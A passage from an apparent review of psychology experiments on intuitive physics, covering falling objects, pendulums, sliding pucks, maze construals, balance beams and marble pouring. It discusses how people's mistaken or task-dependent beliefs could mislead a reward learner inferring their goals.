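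Huber and Krist animated both versions of the task, although Vicovaro's review calls one dynamic and the other static. The versions differed in the answer people had to give. Huber and Krist think that people who indicated the landing imagined the fall, while those who used the scale reasoned about it. If so, the type of response changed the rule people applied. The difference could also come partly from how people expressed their judgments, since turning a brief fall into a point on a rating scale is unfamiliar. People whose eyes seemed to follow the hidden ball did particularly well, but keeping their eyes still did no harm, so the eye movements were probably a by-product of imagining the fall.

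Telling people to imagine an event does not reliably improve their predictions. In the curved-tube study, Kaiser and colleagues told some adults to picture the event, but those adults did no better with the still pictures. Perhaps picturing the event didn't help because it is much less familiar than pouring a drink.

Even relevant experience can mislead people. In a 2015 study by Heiko Hecht, people saw pictures of upright rods and judged which would fall faster if tipped and which would be easier to balance. Rods that differ only in weight fall equally fast and are equally easy to balance. Vicovaro reports that just over 40 percent of people thought the heavier rod would fall faster, and just over 70 percent thought it would be harder to balance. People made more errors on the balancing question, which is closer to bodily experience. They may have remembered that heavy things are tiring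 to hold up, but that doesn't make a heavier rod harder to balance.

### Errors that survive realism

Vicovaro collects many other errors that persist in realistic settings. People believe that a thrown ball keeps speeding up after it leaves the hand and is fastest about a third of the way along its path, although it starts to slow down as soon as it is released. They make this mistake with animated throws as well as still pictures. When Doug Rohrer showed people animations of a ball on a curved ramp, most thought the motion looked more natural when the ball went fastest where the ramp was steepest than when it moved correctly.

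The belief that heavy objects fall much faster is just as persistent, and people hold it even about real objects they can handle. In 2019, Vicovaro and colleagues showed people life-size simulations of wooden and polystyrene spheres falling about two metres. Viewers accepted impossibly fast falls for wood and impossibly slow ones for polystyrene. The belief also affected their estimates of when a partly hidden sphere would land, and it remained in a later experiment where the animation included air resistance.

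Many people think that someone walking parallel to a flat mirror will see their own reflection before they are level with its edge. When researchers tested this with a real mirror, people made larger errors than they did with drawings.

The falling spheres are hard to reconcile with the idea that animation helps whenever only one dimension matters. A falling sphere's motion is very simple, and its weight is irrelevant apart from a small effect of air resistance. Proffitt and Gilden allow for this by saying that accuracy also depends on how many dimensions the observer thinks are involved, so believing that weight matters makes the problem harder. But then we have to know what a person believes before we can predict whether animation will help, and that belief is what a reward learner would use the experiment to infer.

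Most of these cases better fit another pattern, in which motion helps people reject a wrong path or direction but helps much less with a wrong speed. Viewers rejected the curving ball, the sideways drop and the rising water, but accepted falls at impossible speeds, balls that were fastest on the steepest slope, and a satellite that spun faster when it should have slowed. The pendulum also fits, since people recognise where the ball goes when the cord breaks, but Paolo Bozzi found in 1958 that the swing they consider most natural is slower than the real one.

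Some findings don't fit this pattern. Watching videos didn't rid people of the straight-down belief, and Michael McCloskey and his colleagues suggest that the moving carrier distorts the path people see. For speed, Benny Shanon reported in 1976 that people who believed objects fall at a steady speed still picked accelerating falls as more natural, though Vicovaro's team later found that people accepted steady and accelerating falls about equally. The pattern also comes from comparing experiments that used different displays and questions. A direct test would show the same people the same event, once with a wrong path and once with a wrong speed.

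For reward inference, an error that persists across settings can be easier to handle than one that disappears in some of them. If someone overestimates how fast heavy things fall, whether on paper, on a screen or with the object in their hand, one measurement of that belief may be enough for all three. The curved-tube error is harder to handle, because a learner that measured it with diagrams would predict mistakes that the person doesn't make when they see the ball move. But most of this evidence compares group averages, so it doesn't establish that the same individuals keep the same false belief across settings.

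### When looks suggest what an action will do

In these experiments, people judged events they couldn't influence. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, instead had people play a simple platform game with ladders to climb and enemies to avoid. The researchers kept the rules the same but redrew the objects, for instance by replacing them with plain blocks or giving them misleading looks. People took about 2 minutes to finish the original game and over 20 to finish the most heavily disguised version.

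A new player's only clue to what a ladder in the game does is its appearance, so redrawing it changes $\hat T$ directly. It changes which rule the player thinks applies to the object, rather than a speed or a distance. The tenfold increase in time overstates the effect of such beliefs, because the most disguised version also made it hard to see what counted as an object.

Redrawing a ladder could change the reward an observer infers from a player's choices. Suppose a player can climb a ladder to a prize worth 10 or take a detour worth 6, and $\alpha = 1$. If the ladder looks like a ladder, they climb it 98 percent of the time. If it looks like a column of fire, they might expect an even chance of getting the prize or losing a life, which they value at −6. Climbing is then worth only 2 to them, and they do it 2 percent of the time. An observer who knows that the fire is harmless, and assumes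 the player knows it too, would conclude that the player dislikes that route by 8 points. But the player doesn't dislike the route, and would probably start climbing it after touching the flames once.

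## Does the response or goal of a task change the model people use?

Pictures, animations and redrawn ladders change what a person sees. A more direct test of the belief-sharing assumption keeps the scene the same and changes what the person has to do, for example by asking them to catch a ball instead of drawing its path, or to head for a different place in the same maze.

### Catching, releasing and drawing

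The pendulum study by Smith and colleagues comes close to such a test because the same people responded in three ways. Thirty-five undergraduates took part, but the researchers excluded three who seemed to be responding at random. In the catching task, an on-screen knife showed where the cord would break, and the students slid a bucket sideways to catch the ball. In the releasing task, the bucket stayed still and they clicked to cut the cord. They made 240 attempts at each task, five for each of 48 set-ups. Except in one practice trial per task, they could not see the ball fall and learned only whether it had landed in the bucket. Finally, they drew the ball's path on paper for four still diagrams.

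Smith and colleagues' main model predicts the landing point from Newton's laws. The only physical quantity it treats as uncertain is the strength of gravity on the screen, because viewers couldn't tell how far away, and therefore how large, the pendulum was meant to be. To turn this prediction into a catching response, the model places the bucket near the predicted landing point, with a random error that grows with the height of the fall. For releasing, it finds the period when cutting the cord would land the ball in the bucket, then adds a random timing error to the middle of that period.

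Four rival models keep these two response steps but replace Newton's laws with a simpler rule. In the first, the ball drops straight down. In the second, it continues outward along the line of the cord. In the third, it moves in a straight line at an angle that depends on the cord's position. The fourth is an impetus model, in which the ball follows its old arc for a fixed distance and then drops.

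The Newtonian model's predictions correlated with people's average responses at 0.988 for catching and 0.998 for releasing. The exactly correct answers correlated with the responses almost as strongly, at 0.969 and 0.989, so people's errors are a more informative test of the model. People tended to place the bucket too close to the centre of the screen, and they often overshot when releasing the ball. The model's errors correlated with theirs at 0.92 for catching and 0.93 for releasing. On a measure that penalises extra parameters, the model also scored 2,981 points better than the best rival, the angled line, and 3,345 points better than the impetus model.

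The Newtonian model was also the best fit for 24 of the 32 people individually, though that count depends on which models are compared. An earlier version of the analysis, in Smith's (2015) thesis *Principles Underlying Human Physical Prediction*, left out the impetus model, and the Newtonian model fitted 28 people best. The thesis also reports little sign that people had learned the right answers by trial and error. Their catching errors shrank by an estimated 0.66 centimetres over the 240 attempts, about 16 percent of the average error, and this decrease could be due to chance.

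The drawings were much less Newtonian than the catches and releases. Only 7 of the 32 people drew paths that roughly agreed with Newton's laws, and only two got all four right. Twelve drew straight lines at an angle, although gravity should have curved most of the paths. Of the 24 people whose catches and releases were Newtonian, 5 drew roughly Newtonian paths, compared with 2 of the other 8. The model that fitted someone's catches and releases therefore didn't help predict what they would draw.

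Smith and colleagues also compared each person's drawings with their catches. They extended every drawn line to three bucket heights, which gave 12 positions where the person would have put the bucket if they had followed their drawings. On average, these positions correlated at only 0.17 with where the same person actually put the bucket, which was not reliably different from zero. The catches were consistent enough to reveal a stronger relationship, since the average of four catches correlated at 0.52 with the same person's fifth catch in the same set-up.

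People also differed more from one another when they drew. An individual's errors correlated with the average errors of everyone else at 0.76 for catching and 0.53 for releasing, but only 0.29 for drawing. A reward learner could therefore start from a group model for catching, but such a model would describe few people's drawings.

### Two systems or a noisier read-out?

Everyone drew last, so tiredness or boredom could have made the drawings worse. In a second experiment, 67 other students drew the paths with a mouse on the same on-screen pendulum, without catching or releasing anything first. About half watched the pendulum swing before it stopped, and the rest saw only the final still image. Excluding the diagram with the ball at the top of its swing, each group produced 22 correct paths out of about 100. The order of the tasks and the use of pencil and paper are therefore unlikely to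 explain the errors.

Watching the ball swing changed some drawings. When the cord broke at the lowest point, 13 people who had seen only the still image drew a straight drop, compared with 5 who had seen the ball moving. When it broke at the top of the swing, where a straight drop is correct, 24 percent of the still-image group got it right but only 6 percent of the motion group did, because many of them drew the ball continuing sideways. In both cases, people seem to have changed their estimate of the ball's speed rather than the laws they applied, though the groups were too small to rule out a modest improvement in those laws.

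Having only four drawings per person is a more serious problem. The researchers couldn't fit a model to each person's drawings and had to have assistants sort them by shape. The 12 bucket positions are also less informative than 12 catches, because each drawn line supplied three of them. Many lines on paper stopped short of the bucket heights, so the landing points depend partly on how the lines were extended. Because nobody drew the same diagram twice, we don't know how consistent people's drawings are.

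People could still be using the same Newtonian model in all three tasks but expressing it less precisely when they draw. If random error alone had reduced the correlation between drawings and catches to 0.17, a rough calculation from the correlations above suggests that only about 4 percent of the variation in the drawings would come from the person's internal model.

Random error also wouldn't explain why so many people drew straight lines. The step from imagining the path to drawing it would have to be biased as well as noisy. For example, someone might correctly imagine a curved fall but join two points on it with a straight line. This is plausible because nobody told the students how accurate their drawings had to be, so they may have meant to show only the general direction.

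Smith and colleagues mainly reply that a noisy read-out would also have to explain why people give false verbal descriptions even when they haven't drawn anything. This is a reasonable argument for two systems of knowledge, but it relies on studies of other people and other motions, such as thrown and falling objects. In the published abstract, Smith and colleagues also make a slightly weaker claim than in an earlier draft, allowing that people may know some physical principles better than others, as well as using different systems in different tasks.

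Asking people to draw each diagram many times would help to settle the question, because the average of their drawings should move towards the Newtonian path if their errors are random. Asking them to mark only the landing point would test whether they imagine the right curve and then straighten it when they draw. Either way, a few drawings are a poor guide to how someone will catch. Collecting more drawings could eventually let a reward learner recover the model that guides catching if the drawings are a noisy read-out of that model, but not if they come from a separate system.

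### What catching and releasing share

One Newtonian model with the same estimate of gravity fits both catching and releasing, which gives some support to the assumption that people use the same beliefs in both tasks. People's errors in the two tasks correlated at only 0.35, but the model also predicts a low correlation (0.19) because a timing error affects a release but not a catch.

The pendulum on the screen moved like a real one about 1.55 metres long, whose ball would pass the lowest point at about 2.3 metres per second. If someone means to cut the cord there but clicks 50 milliseconds late, the ball lands about 15 centimetres further to the side after falling one metre, although the same person can place the bucket perfectly when catching.

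However, the agreement doesn't show that calibration transfer would work. The researchers fitted the model to both tasks together and didn't test whether an estimate of gravity from one would predict the other. People's beliefs were also close to the truth in both tasks, so an observer who assumed the true dynamics would have done nearly as well. Calibration is most useful when someone has a false belief, and the study provides little evidence on whether false beliefs carry over from catching to releasing.

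### From watching collisions to sliding pucks

Neupärtl, Tatai and Rothkopf (2020), in *Intuitive physical reasoning about objects' masses transfers to a visuomotor decision task*, tested whether people can learn an object's mass by watching it and then use that knowledge to act. Participants slid a simulated puck towards a target by holding down a key. A longer press made the puck go faster, and friction then stopped it.

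A constant force $F$ applied for time $T$ gives a puck of mass $m$ a speed of $FT/m$. If friction slows it at a rate $\mu g$, where $\mu$ is the coefficient of friction, it slides a distance $\Delta x$ given by

$$\Delta x = \frac{1}{2\mu g}\left(\frac{FT}{m}\right)^2, \qquad T = \frac{m}{F}\sqrt{2\mu g\,\Delta x}$$

A puck that is twice as heavy needs a press twice as long, and so does a target four times as far away.

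Sixteen students provided usable data. After some attempts without feedback, they practised with two pucks that differed in mass but looked the same except for their markings, and watched them slide. With this feedback, the students missed the target by 0.93 metres on average. They then slid a new puck without seeing where it went, and the average miss rose to 2.87 metres. After they watched 24 collisions between the new puck and the two familiar ones, they tried the new puck again, still without seeing it slide, and the average miss fell to 1.63 metres.

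Before the collisions, the students seem to have assumed that the new puck was much like the old ones. Students with a new 2.5-kilogram puck pressed the key as if it weighed 1.87 kilograms, which by the formula would send it only 56 percent of the way to the target. Those with a new 1.5-kilogram puck pressed as if it weighed 2.19 kilograms, which would send it more than twice the distance to the target.

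No group repeated the task without seeing the collisions, so the improvement could have come from practice. But the students got no feedback that would have shown them how to improve, and the two groups changed in opposite directions, with the heavy-puck group pressing for longer and the light-puck group for less time. Because the collisions had no friction, they could help the students predict how far the new puck would slide only by revealing its mass. The students must have understood that the two familiar pucks slid differently because one was heavier, then used the collisions to judge how heavy the new puck was by comparison.

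This is good evidence that people can carry a physical quantity from a task in which they only watch to one in which they act. It is weaker evidence that they carry over an exact law, since the vague rule "press longer for a heavier puck" would also have reduced the errors. Neupärtl and colleagues tested the law by comparing the square-root rule with a simpler one, in which press length grows in proportion to distance. The practice data favoured the square-root rule by a factor of nearly 10, but the data from the whole experiment favoured it by a factor of only 2.3. Before the students had seen any puck slide, their presses fit the proportional rule slightly better.

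*Naturalistic embodied interactions elicit intuitive physical behaviour in accordance with Newtonian physics* (Neupärtl, Rothkopf and Tatai, 2021) suggests that the way people respond can affect which rule they follow. People slid real pucks by hand in a virtual environment or propelled simulated ones by pressing keys at a monitor. They followed the square-root rule with the real pucks, even when they couldn't see the result, but the proportional rule with the keys.

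A reward learner that missed this change could be badly wrong about someone's goal. Suppose a person has learned that a half-second press moves a puck one metre, and now wants to move it four metres. They would press for one second if they used the square-root rule, but for two seconds if they used the proportional rule, which would send the puck 16 metres. An observer who had seen this person slide real pucks by hand, and assumed that they used the same rule with the key, would conclude from the two-second press that they wanted the puck to go 16 metres.

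But the two conditions differed in display as well as response. People also know much more about pushing objects by hand than about what a key does in an unfamiliar program, so the proportional rule may be a guess about the key rather than a belief about friction. The guess still belongs in $\hat T$, but following the proportional rule with a key doesn't show that someone has a false idea of how real pucks slide.

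### Leaving out what the goal doesn't need

A change of goal can alter the internal model even if the response stays the same. In *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021) propose that people plan with a simplified model, or construal, that includes only the parts of a situation that are worth the effort of thinking about.

In their mazes, each obstacle has one effect, which is to block anyone who tries to move into it. If $\phi_i$ describes the effect of obstacle $i$, and $c$ is the set of effects the person keeps in mind, their working model of the maze is

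$$\hat T_c(s' \mid s,a) \propto \prod_{i \in c} \phi_i(s' \mid s,a)$$

An obstacle outside $c$ doesn't exist as far as the plan is concerned. The value of a construal is

$$\mathrm{VOR}(c) = U(\pi_c) - |c|$$

$\pi_c$ is the plan that would be best if the maze contained only the effects in $c$. $U(\pi_c)$ measures how well that plan works in the real maze, where each step lowers $U$ by 1, and $|c|$ is the number of effects the person has to keep in mind. An obstacle is worth including if knowing about it raises $U(\pi_c)$ by more than 1, the effort the formula assigns to each obstacle.

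To see how this depends on the goal, suppose someone at a crossroads can go to a café or a library. Wall A blocks the direct way to the café, and wall B blocks the direct way to the library. A person who plans around the relevant wall gets there in 12 steps. One who forgets it walks up to the wall, has to find a way round, and takes 16. Subtracting 1 for each wall they keep in mind gives these values:

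| Walls in the person's plan | Going to the café | Going to the library |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −16 | −16 |
| A only | −13 | −17 |
| B only | −17 | −13 |
| Both | −14 | −14 |

The best model for going to the café contains only wall A, and the best one for going to the library contains only wall B. The person, the map and the true dynamics are the same in both cases.

Ho and colleagues tested the formula in several experiments. In the first, 161 people each steered a dot through twelve mazes with seven movable obstacles, and after each maze rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. People generally reported more awareness of the obstacles that were worth including according to the formula. In a stricter test, 78 people saw two possible positions for an obstacle and had to choose the right one. These mazes included obstacles that mattered to the plan but lay far from the best route,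 so closeness to the route couldn't explain why people remembered them. The formula again predicted which obstacles people remembered.

Other groups helped rule out simpler explanations. Some people looked at the same mazes for the same length of time while doing an unrelated task, and others followed a trail of crumbs along a route someone else had chosen. What these groups remembered didn't fully explain what the planners remembered. In another version, the obstacles stayed hidden until people moved the mouse over them, and the formula predicted which obstacles they checked and for how long.

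These results support the idea that planning determines what people pay attention to, but they don't isolate the effect of the goal. The start, the goal and the obstacles all changed from one maze to the next, so the experiments didn't compare two goals in the same maze. The goal's effect is still plausible because it follows from a formula that did well in other respects.

The experiments also measured attention and memory rather than people's beliefs about the maze. The obstacles were visible in the first experiment, so someone who ignored one while planning could probably still have pointed to it if asked. Goals may therefore change which beliefs people use without changing what they know, and the choice rule requires the beliefs they use.

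### How do people find the right simplification?

Ho and colleagues say that their formula describes the best possible simplification, not how people reach it. To find that simplification using the formula, a person would first have to plan with all the obstacles to work out which are safe to ignore, which would defeat the purpose of simplifying.

*"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (Chen, Cheyette and colleagues, 2026) suggests what those steps might be. In its model, a person starts with almost no obstacles in mind and imagines moving towards the goal. They look just ahead of the imagined position and add an obstacle only when they are about to run into it. They may later forget obstacles they haven't needed for a while.

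When Chen and colleagues reanalysed the maze experiments, their account and the formula predicted people's memory about equally well, with correlations of 0.95 and 0.93. Their account was better at predicting which hidden obstacles people looked at (0.88 against 0.65 in one experiment, and 0.95 against 0.74 in another).

Chen and colleagues then designed a test in which their account and Ho and colleagues' formula make opposite predictions. People saw a ball above a set of obstacles and predicted which of five buckets it would fall into. The ball was certain to hit some obstacles, but they did not affect which bucket it reached. Other obstacles had a large effect on the outcome, but the ball would hit them only about half the time. Ho and colleagues' formula predicts that people will ignore the first kind and remember the second, but people remembered the first kind better. Across obstacles,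 the correlation with people's memory was 0.84 for Chen and colleagues' predictions and −0.65 for the formula's.

On this account, the goal still affects the working model, because it determines where a person imagines going. But the same person with the same goal could build different models on different occasions. Suppose two routes look equally short and an obstacle blocks one of them near the end. The person will represent the obstacle if they imagine the blocked route first, but may never do so if they start with the clear one. The study used still displays with one moving object and a clear target, so it doesn't show how people choose what to represent in a busier scene. Bass and colleagues' cannonball experiments suggest that in such scenes, the wording of the question also matters.

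### When the model depends on the goal

Both accounts create a problem for calibration transfer, because if $\hat T$ depends on the goal, the learner can't hold it fixed while trying different goals.

In the café and library example, an observer could wrongly conclude that a person doesn't know about a wall when they have only left it out of their model for one task. The observer watches the person walk to the café several times, then asks which walls they remember. The person remembers A but not B, so the observer concludes that they don't know about B. Later, the observer sees the person curve around B but doesn't know where they are going. Believing that the person doesn't know about the wall, the observer infers another reason for the detour, such as wanting to pass a shop. In fact, the person is going to the library and has now taken B into account. The observer couldn't have learned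 whether the person knew about B from the walks to the café alone, because that route is the same whether the person includes B or ignores it.

This kind of simplification causes less trouble when an observer looks at one task at a time. By Ho and colleagues' formula, people leave out only details that barely affect how well their current plan works, so an observer who assumes they know the whole maze will usually predict their route well. The mistake in the example comes from applying a model that was good enough for one goal to a different goal.

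People may also leave out something that does matter, for instance if they are rushed or struggle to keep track of several things. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) builds Ho and colleagues' trade-off into a method for interpreting behaviour. In its example, a driver who thinks only about the car they are overtaking may plan a move that risks hitting another car in the passing lane. An observer who assumed the driver had considered both cars would conclude that the driver didn't mind the risk.

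## What decides whether a person simulates or uses a rule?

Simulating takes effort, as does keeping an obstacle in mind in Ho and colleagues' mazes, so people may use a rule instead whenever it is accurate enough and saves enough work. This could answer Davis and colleagues' objection that nobody can say in advance when people will reason in a Newtonian way.

If that is right, a reward learner could infer from the task whether a person is likely to simulate, and so whether an intuitive model measured in another task is likely to apply.

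### Trading accuracy against effort

Smith, Battaglia and Tenenbaum, in *Integrating heuristic and simulation-based reasoning in intuitive physics*, express this trade as the *value of computation*. For a strategy $S$ and a problem $p$, it is

$$\mathrm{VoC}(S,p) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,U(S,p) - C(S,p)\,\big]$$

$U$ is how useful the answer is, and $C$ is the effort it takes to reach it. Both can vary from one attempt to the next, so the formula takes their average, $\mathbb{E}$. The best strategy has the highest total over all the problems the person expects to meet:

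$$S^* = \arg\max_S \sum_{p} \mathrm{VoC}(S,p)$$

A strategy can have several steps. For example, a person might try a quick rule first and simulate only if the rule gives no answer.

Using a rule can be better than simulating, even when it makes a person less accurate, because it can save effort. Suppose someone has to predict which way ten lopsided balance beams will tip. Each right answer earns 1 point, the effort of simulating a beam subtracts 0.2, and the effort of comparing the weights on its two sides subtracts 0.05. If they simulate every beam, they expect to get 7 right, for a net score of 7 − 2 = 5. If they compare weights first, they find that one side is clearly heavier on eight of the beams, and they get five of these right by assuming that the heavier side will fall. They simulate the other two and expect to get 1.4 right. Their total is 6.4 right answers, and subtracting 0.5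 for the comparisons and 0.4 for the simulations leaves a net score of 5.5.

Small changes reverse this result. If a right answer is worth 2, simulating everything is worth 12 and starting with the rule is worth 11.9. If the rule is right on only two of the eight beams, starting with it is worth just 2.5. The account therefore predicts that a person's answer about one beam can depend on how much a right answer is worth and on which other beams they expect to see.

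This formula, like Ho and colleagues', would take too much work to apply exactly. Smith and colleagues suggest that people instead learn from experience which strategies tend to be worthwhile, usually without consciously choosing.

### Balance beams

By the lever law, a balance beam tips towards the side with the greater torque, which is weight times distance from the fulcrum. Three blocks at distance 2 have a torque of 6, so two blocks at distance 4, with a torque of 8, will lift them. Someone who follows the *weight rule* ignores distance and expects the side with three blocks to go down. Since Robert Siegler's work in the 1970s, most researchers have explained such errors by supposing that each person follows a fixed set of rules. Studies in this tradition could typically match over 90 percent of people to one such set.

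Smith and colleagues used realistic pictures of balance beams instead of the usual diagrams and removed the marks that show distance. In three experiments, 98 people judged whether beams would tip left, tip right or balance. Some beams carried irregular shapes, some carried a mixture of wood, brick and iron, and some rested on wide or off-centre supports. Even on the plainest beams, the researchers couldn't match 41 of the 98 people to any of Siegler's rules.

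They then searched for the combination of steps that best predicted people's answers, and found that two sequences and a little guessing were enough. In both sequences, people first check whether the beam looks symmetrical and, if it does, answer that it will balance. If it doesn't, in the sequence that accounts for 56 percent of judgments, people simulate what will happen. In the other, which accounts for 36 percent, they compare the weights first. If one side is noticeably heavier, they expect it to fall, and otherwise they simulate. The remaining 8 percent of judgments are guesses.

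The mixture model gets 51 percent of the beams right, compared with 53 percent for people, and it makes its mistakes on much the same beams (a correlation of 0.89). The researchers compared it with other models by fitting each one to half of the beams and testing it on the rest. On log-likelihood, which measures how probable a model makes people's actual answers, the mixture model scored 199 points higher than a set of traditional rules and 734 higher than pure simulation. Pure simulation's poor score is consistent with Marcus and Davis's earlier finding about balance beams.

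The mixture also predicted 85 of the 98 individuals better than pure simulation did, and 73 better than any single rule did. Many of these differences were small, though. Compared with a single rule, the mixture was reliably better for 26 people and reliably worse for 5.

Smith and colleagues used the model, without refitting it, to predict how 27 new people would judge beams that combined odd shapes, mixed materials and unusual supports. The model's predicted accuracy for each beam correlated at 0.79 with people's actual accuracy. A mixture of strategies measured on some beams can therefore apply to others, at least on average across a group.

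The mixture also explains the *torque-difference effect*. Ferretti and Butterfield reported in 1986 that children judge a beam more accurately when the two torques are further apart. People who simulate should show this effect, because a small error about where the blocks are is less likely to change the outcome when one torque is much larger, whereas people who strictly follow the weight rule should not, because they consider only which side is heavier. Smith and colleagues found the effect in 21 adults, even after leaving out the most extreme beams. The mixture model, fitted to the earlier experiments, predicted accuracy on each beam with a correlation of 0.87. A model that used only rules, with the same uncertainty about what people saw, predicted a clear improvement only on beams with equal weights.

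### How thirty trials change later answers

The last experiment tested whether people's strategy depends on the problems they have just solved. Forty-seven people judged 30 training beams and, after each answer, watched a film of what the beam did. Ten of the beams, the same for everyone, balanced and had equal weights on each side, so the weight rule couldn't be used to pick a side. Each of the other 20 had more weight on one side but blocks further out on the other. For 24 people, the heavier side fell on 16 of these 20 beams, so the weight rule was right for 80 percent of them. For the other 23, the heavier side fell on only 4, so the rule was right for 20 percent.

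Everyone then judged the same set of 150 new beams without feedback. Each beam had more weight on one side and greater distance on the other. The table shows how often people expected the heavier side to fall.

| What the test beam really does | Weight rule right 80% of the time in training | Weight rule right 20% of the time in training |
|---|---|---|
| Heavier side falls | 72% | 50% |
| Lighter side falls | 31% | 18% |
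| Balances | 47% | 38% |
| All test beams | 50% | 36% |

A gap as large as the overall one would arise by chance about 1.5 percent of the time. The groups were about equally accurate (49 and 46 percent), so the training changed which beams people got wrong more than how many.

Smith and colleagues conclude that the first group used the weight rule more often. They doubt that people changed how they simulate, since 30 accurate films would then have had to change a lifetime of physical knowledge and make it more biased. But they point out that most people rarely judge balance from a still picture, so there may have been little knowledge to change. Alternatively, the second group may have learned the opposite rule, because the side with its blocks further out fell on 16 of their 20 lopsided beams. The experiment had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the first group moved towards the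 weight rule or the second moved away from it.

The result matters for the belief-sharing assumption whichever of these explanations is right. Both groups had the same pictures, question and buttons, and only the preceding problems differed. Solving the hose problem first had little clear effect on how Kaiser and colleagues' students answered the ball problem, but those students never learned whether their answers were right. Earlier problems may affect later answers only when people get feedback.

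This complicates calibration transfer in practice, because the calibration tasks are themselves preceding problems. Suppose an observer tries to find out what someone believes by showing them a series of beams with feedback, and the heavier side happens to fall on most of them. The person may come to rely on the weight rule more than before. The observer would then measure a belief that the calibration had partly created and that might fade once the person returned to ordinary life.

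### Pouring marbles

If simulation takes effort, people should be more likely to give it up when the event they have to imagine takes longer. Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A simulation-heuristics dual-process model for intuitive physics* by asking 42 students how far a cup of marbles has to tilt before one falls out. The 54 conditions combined three cup shapes, three marble shapes, three marble sizes and two filling levels. For each condition, every student saw a still picture of an upright cup and set the angle with a slider.

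When the true angle was below about 65 degrees, people overestimated it by an average of 7.8 degrees. Above that, they underestimated it by an average of 9.9 degrees. A noisy simulation predicted their answers well for the smaller angles (a correlation of 0.89) but couldn't reproduce the underestimates for the larger ones. A simple rule predicted the answers for the larger angles well (a correlation of 0.84). The rule starts from 90 degrees and adds or subtracts a fixed amount for each feature of the cup and marbles.

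Li and colleagues therefore proposed that people simulate short pours and use a rule for long ones. They assumed that people imagine the cup turning at a steady speed, so a larger angle takes longer to simulate. The model fit best with the switch at 68.2 degrees. The table compares the combined model with its two parts over all 54 conditions.

| Model | Correlation with people's answers | Typical error in degrees |
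|---|---|---|
| Simulation, then rule above 68.2 degrees | 0.83 | 10.0 |
| Simulation only | 0.77 | 17.5 |
| Rule only | 0.73 | 12.1 |

Li and colleagues acknowledge that they fitted the model to all the conditions and didn't test it on new ones, so these figures probably overstate its accuracy. The overstatement may be small, because they fitted the rule to the true angles and tuned only a few numbers, such as the switching point and the amount of noise, to people's answers.

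A more serious problem is that one strategy could produce both kinds of error. People who are unsure often choose an answer near the middle of a scale, which makes them overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones. The slider ran from 0 to 135 degrees, so its midpoint was 67.5, almost exactly where the errors changed direction. The rule's success above the boundary is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a formula of this kind, fitted to the true angles, usually predicts a narrower range than the real one. It would therefore tend to underestimate the largest angles however people made their judgments. Repeating the experiment with a slider that went up to 180 degrees would help separate the explanations. If the point where the errors change direction moved with the midpoint, the effort of simulating would probably explain little of the pattern.

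It is also unclear how people would know when to switch. Someone who had imagined turning the cup to 68 degrees without losing a marble would know the answer was more than 68. Yet people's underestimates average nearly 10 degrees, which suggests many gave answers below 68 for cups that pour just past the boundary. They could have judged from the picture that the simulation would take too long, but the model doesn't include a way to make that judgment.

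Some support comes from another task, reasoning about fluids, which Wang and Ullman studied in *Resource bounds on mental simulations*. Li and colleagues cite this work as evidence that the pattern of people's predictions changes as the simulation becomes more demanding.

The change in the marble task could mislead a reward learner, whatever its cause. Suppose a person wants marbles to fall out of a cup that pours at 90 degrees. They expect it to pour at 80, so they set a machine to tilt it to 85. A learner that had tested them only on cups that pour early would have found that they overestimate the pouring angle by about 8 degrees. It would assume that they expected this cup to pour at 98 and conclude that they wanted to keep the marbles in.

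### One moving object at a time

People can choose how much effort to make, but they may also face limits that no amount of effort can overcome. Halely Balaban and Tomer Ullman looked for such a limit in nine experiments with 313 people (*The capacity limits of moving objects in the imagination*, 2025). People watched one or two bouncing balls vanish, then had to imagine the motion continuing until a set point, such as hitting the ground.

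When people imagined one ball moving, their estimates matched its true motion. With two balls, a model that moves one ball at a time fit their answers better than one that moves both together. Further experiments showed that the difficulty didn't come from having to make two responses. People did somewhat better when the balls moved in tandem, and far better when both stayed visible. The limit therefore seems to apply to imagining motion, not watching it. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Researchers uncover surprising limit on human imagination* (2025), Balaban and Ullman had expected people to manage three or four objects.

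Offering people money for correct answers didn't seem to help. If people were simulating one ball at a time to save effort, a large enough reward should have persuaded some of them to simulate more. The result fits better with a fixed limit on how many balls people can simulate at once, although they may already have been trying as hard as they could without the money.

A limit like this can look like a false belief about physics. Suppose two balls vanish at the top of their bounces, one half a second from the ground and the other a full second. Someone who imagines the shorter fall and then the longer one, each at its real speed, will expect the second ball to land after 1.5 seconds. The time an object takes to fall a given distance is proportional to $1/\sqrt{g}$, so an observer who thinks the person imagined both falls together would conclude that they believe gravity is $(1/1.5)^2$, or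 44 percent, of its true strength. The same person would show no such error with one ball.

If people can move only one object in their imagination, it is hard to see how they could simulate the collapse of the ten-block towers that Battaglia and colleagues studied. Ullman says he can picture a tower falling and that it doesn't feel limited. People may save work in some way that the original model leaves out.

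### Cheaper ways to simulate

Zhu, Hamrick and colleagues, in *A resource-rational model of physical abstraction for efficient mental simulation*, propose that people save work by grouping objects into chunks when there are too many to simulate separately. For example, someone might imagine the top half of a tower toppling as a single piece. Leaving out objects that seem irrelevant, as Bass and colleagues proposed for the cannonball, would also save work.

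People may also combine simulation and rules within one judgment. Sosa and colleagues timed people as they reasoned about a ball's path. If people only simulated, they should take longer when the ball has further to travel. But someone who notices that a solid table lies between the ball and its target can answer without simulating its path. The response times showed signs of both simulation and rules, and a model that combined the two could account for them, but existing models could not. In a 2025 paper, the same three researchers argue that people blend the two depending on the task and the state of the scene.

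People's beliefs are harder to infer when they combine simulation and rules within a problem than when they use only one. Someone might simulate a ball until its last bounce and then apply a rule to the rest of its path. If their answer is wrong, an observer who sees only the answer can't tell whether the error came from the simulation or the rule.

People also seem to simplify the shapes of objects. In an experiment that Yichen Li and others published in 2023, 178 people watched one shape move towards another, which then disappeared from view, and pressed a key when they thought the two had met. They pressed about 31 milliseconds earlier when the moving shape was heading into a notch than when heading for a bulge, although the true collision time was the same. They seem to have imagined the notch as partly filled in. Another 50 people were more likely to miss a small triangle added inside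 a notch than one added to a bulge.

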